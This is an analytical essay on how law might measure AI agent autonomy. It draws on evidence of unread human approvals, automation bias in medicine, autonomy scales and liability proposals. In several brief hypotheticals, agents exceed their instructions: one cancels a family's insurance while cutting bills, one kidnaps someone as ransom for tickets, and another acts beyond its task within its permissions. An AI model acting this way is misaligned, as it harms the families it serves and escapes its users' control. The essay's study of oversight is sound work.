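Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, which is too late to prevent a payment or a file deletion.

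Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and the share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. These figures are rough because Claude classified the actions and the company could not see any checks customers made afterwards.

Its August data concern people who do receive requests for approval. Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to carry out a single action but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The 97% proves little alone, since most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

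That level may not carry over well, because the testers had none of their own files at stake and people may be more careful with their own work. Anthropic was also making the case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss.

An independent survey by Wu and colleagues supports this. In it, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code and 67% among the rest, which was not a significant difference. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to say they often did this than those who did not (70% versus 43%). The sample was not representative and the answers were self-reported, though people seldom overstate how careless they are.

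Users sometimes give uninformed approval because the request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not give the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but does not show what the script does.

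In medicine, researchers can compare the software's advice with the right answer. A 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomly assigned 44 doctors to two groups. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, which for one group contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% and the other 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

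In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors answered questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with its sources. Accuracy over 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases the doctor had been right at first and the AI was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. The numbers are small, and the doctors themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so the study shows an association and not a cause.

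In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, experts dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right. Calculated the same way, Chanda's figure is only about 3% (23 correct answers lost in 736 decisions), so a low overall rate can coexist with a high rate in the few cases where the human check is needed.

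*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients for specialist visits. The trial found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and the notes of those who did not. The doctors were evidently not just copying, though the comparison does not show what they would have done with wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable, which fits the evidence better than any single rate.

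### What unread approval does to the tests

The definition of an electronic agent and the formal side of investment discretion both treat a click as the user's decision. The household assistant in setting 2 sends the family forty requests a week, or about 2,000 a year. If one in a hundred is wrong, about 20 a year will be mistakes. A family as alert as Anthropic's testers would stop about three of them, and one as tired as the testers were late in a session would stop one. Parents may notice a $400 blender more readily than a tester notices a dangerous command, so they could stop more, but they are unlikely to stop close to 20.

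This makes the odd pattern between settings 2 and 3 look more sensible. Choosing two funds and a monthly limit resembles approving a plan, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. That may be partly because people have stronger opinions about plans, but it also suggests that they give plans more thought. A family in setting 3 probably thinks carefully about its one decision, while a family in setting 2 may make forty decisions a week with little thought about each. The adviser and trust tests treat setting 2 as more regulated than setting 3, which fits this evidence better than ranking software by whether a person approves each step.

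The FDA's condition for doctors' software is that the doctor can review the basis for a recommendation. Chanda's results suggest that a program that meets this condition can still lead a doctor to abandon a right answer because it shows a source. But the doctors also corrected 110 wrong answers after seeing the AI's answers and sources, so the results do not suggest that makers should hide the sources. According to the National Law Review, the FDA also considers how automated the software is when it decides whether a doctor can review the basis. It considers urgency too, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency has not explained when a decision is time-critical.

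Other approaches, such as Chang's theory of when a software supplier is an employer's agent, depend on how people behave in practice. They avoid the fiction that a user's click is always a meaningful decision, but they need records. A firm that runs the whole product can produce these, as Anthropic did by counting approvals in Claude Code, so it will struggle to argue that it could not have known how people used the product. A firm that only supplies the model to other companies has a better excuse. Anthropic says that it cannot reliably link such customers' separate requests into sessions. Users keep few records of their own, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited what their agents did.

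Even in good records, a long history of approvals may not show growing trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A supplier might still cite that history to show that a family wanted the assistant to have more freedom.

Automated checks also don't count under these tests. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check stopped more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did. If a family used such a check instead of clicking to approve purchases without reading them, its shopping would probably be safer. But under the definition of an electronic agent, the family would move from setting 2 to setting 3, where no individual reviews anything.

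## What could a legal test of autonomy measure?

Few existing tests measure an AI agent's freedom directly. Some writers have proposed tests that would, and others would assign responsibility regardless of how much freedom the agent has.

Two families who use the household assistant make good test cases. The Novaks keep it in setting 2 and approve all forty requests it makes each week without reading them, so the software in effect makes decisions that are formally theirs. The Okoros let it manage $60,000 of savings in setting 4, where it may buy and sell anything, but for a year it has only bought the same fund once a month.

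### Scales of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to run without the user's involvement. Each of its five levels describes the user's role:

1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time.
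3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and works.
4. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential.
5. An observer can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot otherwise steer it.

The scale deliberately leaves out what the agent is able to do. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy on this scale than one that has many tools but keeps asking for advice. The scale therefore measures how independently an agent acts, not how much it can choose. A law that used the scale alone would rate a standing order for coffee as more autonomous than an assistant that can choose among all the shares on the market but consults the family about each one.

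The Novaks count as approvers, but so would a couple who studied every basket. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" as an unsolved problem at level 4. It also notes that levels 4 and 5 can carry similar risks if a level 4 agent needs only a click to do what a level 5 agent does alone.

The essay's proposal for autonomy certificates is relevant to the Okoros. An independent body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it can operate. A year of routine purchases would not lower that level, just as a trust with the power to vary its investments counts as a business even if it never uses that power. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent's tools or environment changed, which could be often for an assistant that keeps connecting to new shops.

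The essay proposes finding an agent's level by giving it increasing help until it passes a test. Suppose a shopping assistant must complete 90 of 100 tasks to pass. It completes 70 alone and 93 when a tester answers its requests for approval, so it is at level 4. If the assistant is then given a better model and completes 91 alone, it moves to level 5 without any new permission. The procedure therefore partly measures ability, which the essay otherwise keeps separate from autonomy.

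The policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (Interface, 2025), from a European think tank, sorts agents into five levels of autonomy to help courts decide who should pay for harm. The levels depend on the range of an agent's tasks, who decides when and how it acts, and how much of the outside world it can reach. The user is liable at low levels, and more of the liability falls on developers (the firms that built the model or the software around it) at high levels. The brief is inconsistent about where this shift begins. Its summary puts the start at level 3, but its main text keeps the user in charge through level 3 and moves liability away at levels 4 and 5. This leaves it unclear whether the supplier of a level 3 agent would bear more of the liability.

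Interface bases the shift in responsibility on the control users can realistically exercise. The Novaks could have read forty requests a week, so they would probably remain liable. If the assistant sent four hundred a day, they could not have read them all, and responsibility would start to move to the supplier. A court could apply this test without finding out what the family actually read.

This approach would be oddly favourable to the Okoros. Their assistant is near the top of the scale, so the supplier would bear more of the loss even if an ordinary monthly purchase went wrong. A family could then protect itself by granting its assistant powers the family never meant to use. Interface describes this as a moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost, and proposes keeping users responsible for choosing an agent carefully and overseeing it.

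### What Britain did for self-driving cars

British law already shifts responsibility in this way for cars. As Interface explains, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 the person in the car, the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for how the car drives in self-driving mode. The manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer promptly compensates the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

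The Act's test is who is driving at the time. If the Okoros owned a car but never switched on its self-driving feature, they would remain the drivers, whatever the car could do. The Novaks resemble a driver who uses lane-keeping assistance while looking at a phone. The car has not taken over the driving, so the inattentive driver is still liable.

Driving is much easier to define than the work of a household assistant. A driver steers, accelerates and brakes, and at any moment either a person or the car is doing so. Nobody has written such a short list for shopping, investing and filing tax returns. The rules of the road are also the same for every passenger, whereas whether an assistant has done well depends on the family. One family might want a $90 coffee grinder as a birthday present, while another would consider it a mistake. Handing over control is simpler in a car too, because the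 car can warn the driver to take over. An assistant may be doing three jobs at once, with the family in charge of only one.

The Act also requires the authorities to approve a car before it may drive itself. Passengers can rely on that approval, and the firm knows its legal position before it sells the car. No comparable approval exists for AI agents, so Interface concludes that users must take more care in choosing one and developers must explain more about what their agents can do. When Interface published its brief in April 2025, self-driving cars were not yet in use on British roads, so there was little evidence that the shift in liability made firms more careful.

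### Judging what the software does

No legal system has made an AI system a legal person, according to the paper *Law at the Speed of AI* (November 2026). Several legal scholars think courts don't need AI to have legal personhood, because they can look at how the software behaves and then hold people responsible for it.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) starts from the premise that courts can find intent without looking inside anyone's mind. In Lucy v. Zehmer (1954), a man said he had been joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm, but a Virginia court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional where an area of law requires it, and attribute that conduct to the people and firms behind the software.

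Gervais and Nay answer the possible objection that this makes the software in effect a legal person. They separate status, which concerns who has rights and duties, from attribution. If an AI agent's conduct is attributed to a company, the agent gains no right to sue or own property, and the company remains liable.

They propose five factors for deciding when to treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional:

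- how far its behaviour goes beyond what a human told it to do
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when something blocks it
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky or vulnerable the setting is

For the second factor, they ran fifty trials in which an agent met repeated failures. Agents sometimes gave up, but none drifted to a different goal. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the law firm Jones Walker, note that the factors are not part of any recognised legal test but find them useful for organising evidence.

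The reliance factor is relevant to the Novaks. If the supplier designed an "approve all" button and a reassuring green tick, their unread approvals are partly the result of its design, which strengthens the case for attributing the purchases to the supplier. For the Okoros, the factors are hard to apply until the assistant does something harmful, so a supplier could not use them before opening for business to find out whether it must register.

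*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin 2024) reaches a similar result from the opposite premise, that AI programs have no intentions. A law that punishes only intentional acts could therefore let the people who use these programs escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would either presume that a program intends the foreseeable consequences of what it does, or judge the people behind it by an objective standard such as reasonable care. They argue that the main reason for considering what a human defendant actually knew or meant is to protect liberty, for example so that people are not afraid to speak, and that software has no liberty to protect.

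Ayres and Balkin give the example of a language model that invents a list of crimes and attributes them to a real person. They would treat the model as a product that may be defective and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent such answers, rather than whether the model was as careless as a bad journalist.

Desai and Riedl accuse Ayres and Balkin of applying a "duck test", which treats software as an agent in law if it acts like one. The criticism is fair to the title of Ayres and Balkin's paper but less fair to its argument, because they state that human beings, not the programs, are always the responsible actors.

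Their most useful idea for classifying suppliers is that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human with an AI agent. If a human shopper knew that the Novaks never read the forty proposals she sent them each week, a court would expect her to point out the unusual ones. The supplier would have to make its software do the same. For the Okoros, a court could ask whether a reasonable firm would have left all $60,000 open to trading when the family needed one purchase a month.

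Ayres and Balkin wrote about duties of care, but a legislature could extend their idea to legal status. Country S could then tax the foreign company as if its saleswoman Clara still worked there, if legislators also decided where software acts.

### Responsibility whatever the degree of autonomy

California has taken a simpler approach with AB 316, which bans blaming an AI's autonomy. The bill was signed on 13 October 2025 and is now *Civil Code section 1714.46*. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and the law firm Baker Botts reports that the law took effect on 1 January 2026.

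The statute leaves other defences in place, which a California Legislature analysis attributes to amendments made in September 2025. A defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and can argue that someone else was partly at fault. Lee and colleagues stress that the statute does not create strict liability, which is liability without proof of carelessness.

Suppose a family in California tells an AI assistant to cut the household's bills, and it cancels their home insurance a week before a fire. The supplier cannot defend itself by saying the assistant did this on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the cancellation, or that the family was careless to give such a broad instruction.

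The foreseeability argument is close to the one the statute bars. The more freely an AI agent chooses its steps, the easier it is for a supplier to say that nobody could have predicted them. Courts can counter this argument by asking whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, whatever steps the software took. For example, losing a useful policy is an obvious risk of telling software to cut bills.

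AB 316 treats the Novaks and the Okoros alike, because it does not depend on how much freedom either family gave the assistant. But it only removes a defense, so a plaintiff must still have a claim under some other rule. It does not make anyone a broker, an adviser or a tax return preparer.

A proposed federal law would remove an excuse and also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November 2026 (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that on 4 December it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of the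 draft's measures would start only after 18 months.

The draft is about frontier AI, the most advanced models, so liability might fall on the company that trained the model rather than on the assistant's supplier. A pizzeria left with a thousand unwanted pizzas looks like a third party, though the family that gave the instruction probably does not. Much will also depend on whose intention counts, since the model's developer had no intention about pizzas. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

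All these rules need a defendant whom a court can reach. In a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that having such a defendant matters more than whether software is a legal person. Companies, Hindu idols and rivers have had legal personality, but always through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. Some AI agents act with no such human behind them. The Novaks and the Okoros both have a supplier to sue, so her concern applies more to cases like the AI manager whose developer has given up all control.

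### Leaving it to the courts

The AI policy writer Dean Ball doubts that anyone can design the right test in advance, arguing that nobody can foresee all the complications AI agents will cause. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, a 2024 Hyperdimensional piece he called speculative, he would let judges adapt agency law one dispute at a time, as they did for employees who ran personal errands during working hours.

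Ball presumes that an AI agent is a tool and that its user is responsible for what it does, unless the agent wildly exceeds the scope of its "employment". A court would determine that scope from the user agreement, the developer's standing instructions to the model and the user's own requests. If a user asks for a flight, booking one is within scope, but kidnapping an airline executive's son and demanding tickets as ransom is not. Ball accepts that the answer in the many cases between these is "it depends".

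He also rejects thresholds based on capability, because it is hard to say whether a bank's trading program that may earn millions in a day but cannot write a poem is more capable than a chatbot that can write one but may earn nothing. He does not accept that people need a new legal framework for systems they don't understand, since drivers are responsible for cruise control even if they don't know how it works.

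Under Ball's presumption, the Novaks pay for what they approved, whether or not they read it. The Okoros also pay unless the assistant does something far outside their instruction, and little falls outside an instruction that broad. Ball's approach leaves the largest risks with the users who gave the vaguest instructions, whereas Interface would move them to developers. His approach gives users a good reason to set limits, but most families know less than the supplier about what can go wrong.

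Kolt mentions a compromise that treats agency as a spectrum, with a stronger case for applying agency law to more autonomous AI agents. Judges would still need a way to place an agent on the spectrum.

Case-by-case development works best where courts already make the rules, as they do for contracts and accidents. It is less useful for tax and licensing. A judge cannot invent a new kind of permanent establishment when a treaty defines the term, and nobody sues over tax that a country never had the right to collect. Case-by-case development is also slow. In the Workday case, the central question is still open after nearly four years.

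### Trouble with a single measure

If a legislature adopted one autonomy scale and applied every regulatory statute only from level 4 upwards, the seller of the 1980s tax program with the outdated depreciation rule would escape, because the program did nothing without the customer. Its errors would still cost the Treasury just as much. An autonomy level also doesn't measure potential harm, which is why the FDA's proposed framework for medical AI has a second axis for it. Gervais and Nay think variation between areas of law is desirable, and would accept that the same conduct might count as intentional in an accident claim but not in a prosecution.

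Variation is a problem for firms, because a broker that must register in advance cannot wait for a court to weigh five factors. With a fixed threshold, a firm can know in advance whether the rule applies, but also how to avoid it. Interface hopes that developers would respond to higher liability at level 5 by building level 3 or 4 agents with real points of control, such as approval for payments. Some would, but others could add an approval button that users press without reading the request, as with the Novaks. A supplier could also divide one assistant into three products that pass work to one another, each with a modest level of autonomy.

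Vague standards are harder to design around because a court can look at the whole arrangement. Legislators can get some of this benefit, and some of the certainty of a rule, by using a clear rule for registration and a vague standard for harm. A supplier would then know which licence it needs, but could not use having a licence, or not needing one, as proof that it took care.

### Permissions or behaviour

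A test of autonomy has to measure either what the AI agent was allowed to do or what it did. The two families get opposite answers depending on which one the test measures.

| | Granted permissions | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The Novaks | The family decides | The software decides |
| The Okoros | The software decides | The software follows a routine |
| When the supplier knows the answer | Before the agent starts | After some weeks or months of use |
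| Records needed | Dated lists of accounts, tools and spending limits; who could change them; the family's instructions, including those typed in conversation; the model version | Each action and the request behind it; whether a person approved it and how quickly; refusals and reversals; attempts to go beyond the instructions |
| Who has the records | Mostly the supplier | The supplier if the software reports back, otherwise only the family's device |
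| How a supplier could game it | Split the powers between several products | Delay the "approve" button so that approvals look considered |

Records of permissions are easy to keep and exist before anything goes wrong. Their main weakness is that an agent can go beyond its task without breaking any permission, and only a log of its actions would show this.

Logs would quickly show that the Novaks were approving baskets without reading them. If the family approved forty baskets in two minutes, it spent an average of three seconds on each. Chang's argument about rejections that arrive faster than anyone could read applies to approvals too. But a supplier would have to record how long each parent looked at each request, and many families would object to that more than to a wrong delivery.

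Logs are much less informative in the Okoros' case, because twelve purchases are too few. An assistant with a one-in-five chance of departing from the routine each month would still get through a year without doing so about 7% of the time. A model update could also change the odds suddenly. For a power that could cost the family $60,000, the permission is better evidence of risk than a year without departures.

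The law also needs a rule for missing records, or suppliers will have a reason not to keep any. Gervais and Nay suggest that courts draw an adverse inference, assuming the worst, when a firm controlled an AI agent's deployment but cannot reconstruct what the agent did. That seems fair to a supplier that runs the agent on its own servers, but less fair to a developer that published a model for others to install.

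A regulator could use both measures, starting with permissions. These would determine the supplier's status on the first day, so the Okoros' supplier would have to register as an adviser with discretion. Behaviour could add duties later but never remove them. If the regulator found from the logs in spring that the Novaks approved everything within three seconds, their supplier would have until summer to send fewer and clearer requests, or accept the duties of a firm that makes the decisions itself.
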